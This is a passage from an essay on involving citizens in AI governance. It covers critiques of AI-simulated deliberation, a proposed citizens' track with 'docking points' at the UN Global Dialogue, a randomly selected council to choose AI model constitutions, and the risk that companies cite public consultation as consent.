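According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, members of an assembly form bonds and take responsibility for their proposals as a group. A member of parliament who rejected the EPFL proposals, for example, could expect to hear from someone who had helped write them. When AI combines the answers of people who never meet, no group exists to defend the result, and better models would not change that.

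Some researchers go further and use AI to simulate the citizens. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, because the simulation replaces the participation it is supposed to represent. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) is about a less ambitious use, in which AI helps people deliberate better themselves. Stanford's online platform already uses AI to assist discussions among real people.

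### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to connect local discussions with international talks. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the campaign published a white paper on 6 July 2026 to coincide with the opening of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The white paper's authors came from the university and three other organisations based in Britain, including the Ada Lovelace Institute.

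Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes that communities hold their own assemblies on AI and that international bodies create "docking points", formal occasions on which officials must hear the results and respond. Davies asks leaders to commit to these occasions and funders to pay for both the local assemblies and the institutions that link them to international talks. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the UN identify questions for public discussion, invite assemblies around the world to take them up, and hear their answers at the 2027 dialogue. In September 2026 the campaign for a citizens' track was still designing a toolkit for such assemblies, at workshops listed by Citizens' Track on AI.

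This plan is cheaper than a single world assembly and does not depend on one organiser's choice of experts. But its results would be harder to combine, because groups in Kampala and Glasgow might have different briefings and answer different questions, and it still needs people to turn up. Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, observes that the UN dialogue reaches organisations able to take part in international meetings, but not the descendants of escaped slaves in rural Rio de Janeiro who associate AI with surveillance, or poor families in Albuquerque who learn about technology at the library. She recommends working through people the community already trusts, such as teachers and health workers. Denver's housing authority publicised digital programmes with this kind of help, whereas similar programmes in Atlanta went unnoticed without it.

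A docking point obliges officials to listen to citizens but gives citizens no vote. The UN dialogue cannot stop a company from training a model, so even an assembly that persuaded every delegate would need national governments to act.

### A council to choose AI constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a way to give citizens some power without a new ban. The US government would choose 100 people at random for a People's AI Constitution Council. They would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. The council would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures.

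A company could ignore the council, but it would lose federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to give up that business, and thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard. Unlike the EPFL assembly, the council would make a choice that directly affects companies.

The council's members could not write a constitution themselves, though later councils could amend the ones in force. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training material, so the companies would help train the people judging them. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would vet that material, analyse the drafts and recommend changes when AI became more capable. A president who disliked the council's choices could try to influence the centre. Letting independent critics of the companies write part of the training material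 would be an easy improvement.

The time commitment would also limit who could serve. Denise, the invented bus driver, could perhaps manage two weekends, but she would need a salary and the right to return to her job to take a post lasting more than two years.

For superintelligence, the council's main limitation is that it would not decide whether a company may build a far more capable model. Its subject is the constitution, which tells a model how to behave, and a good constitution would not be enough if developers cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

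### Consultation as cover

A company can hold a serious public discussion of how its AI products should behave and then cite it as consent to building them. If 503 people agree that an AI agent should ask before it spends money, they have not agreed that the company should build agents, or anything more powerful. This can happen without bad faith, because companies pay for research they can use, and advice on an agent's settings is easier to use than advice to stop building agents.

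Some supporters of consultation describe its purpose in ways that invite this suspicion. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said of the forum with Microsoft and others that "we're building trust". Kris Rose, who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, hopes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that public involvement will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Wynne made the same complaint about the British government's 2004 plan for public debate.

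The best protection is to settle the terms before anyone meets. A sponsor can promise in writing to publish the whole result, answer each recommendation by a fixed date and let members add their own questions. For an assembly on superintelligence, the sponsor would also have to say what it will do if members conclude that superintelligence should never be built.
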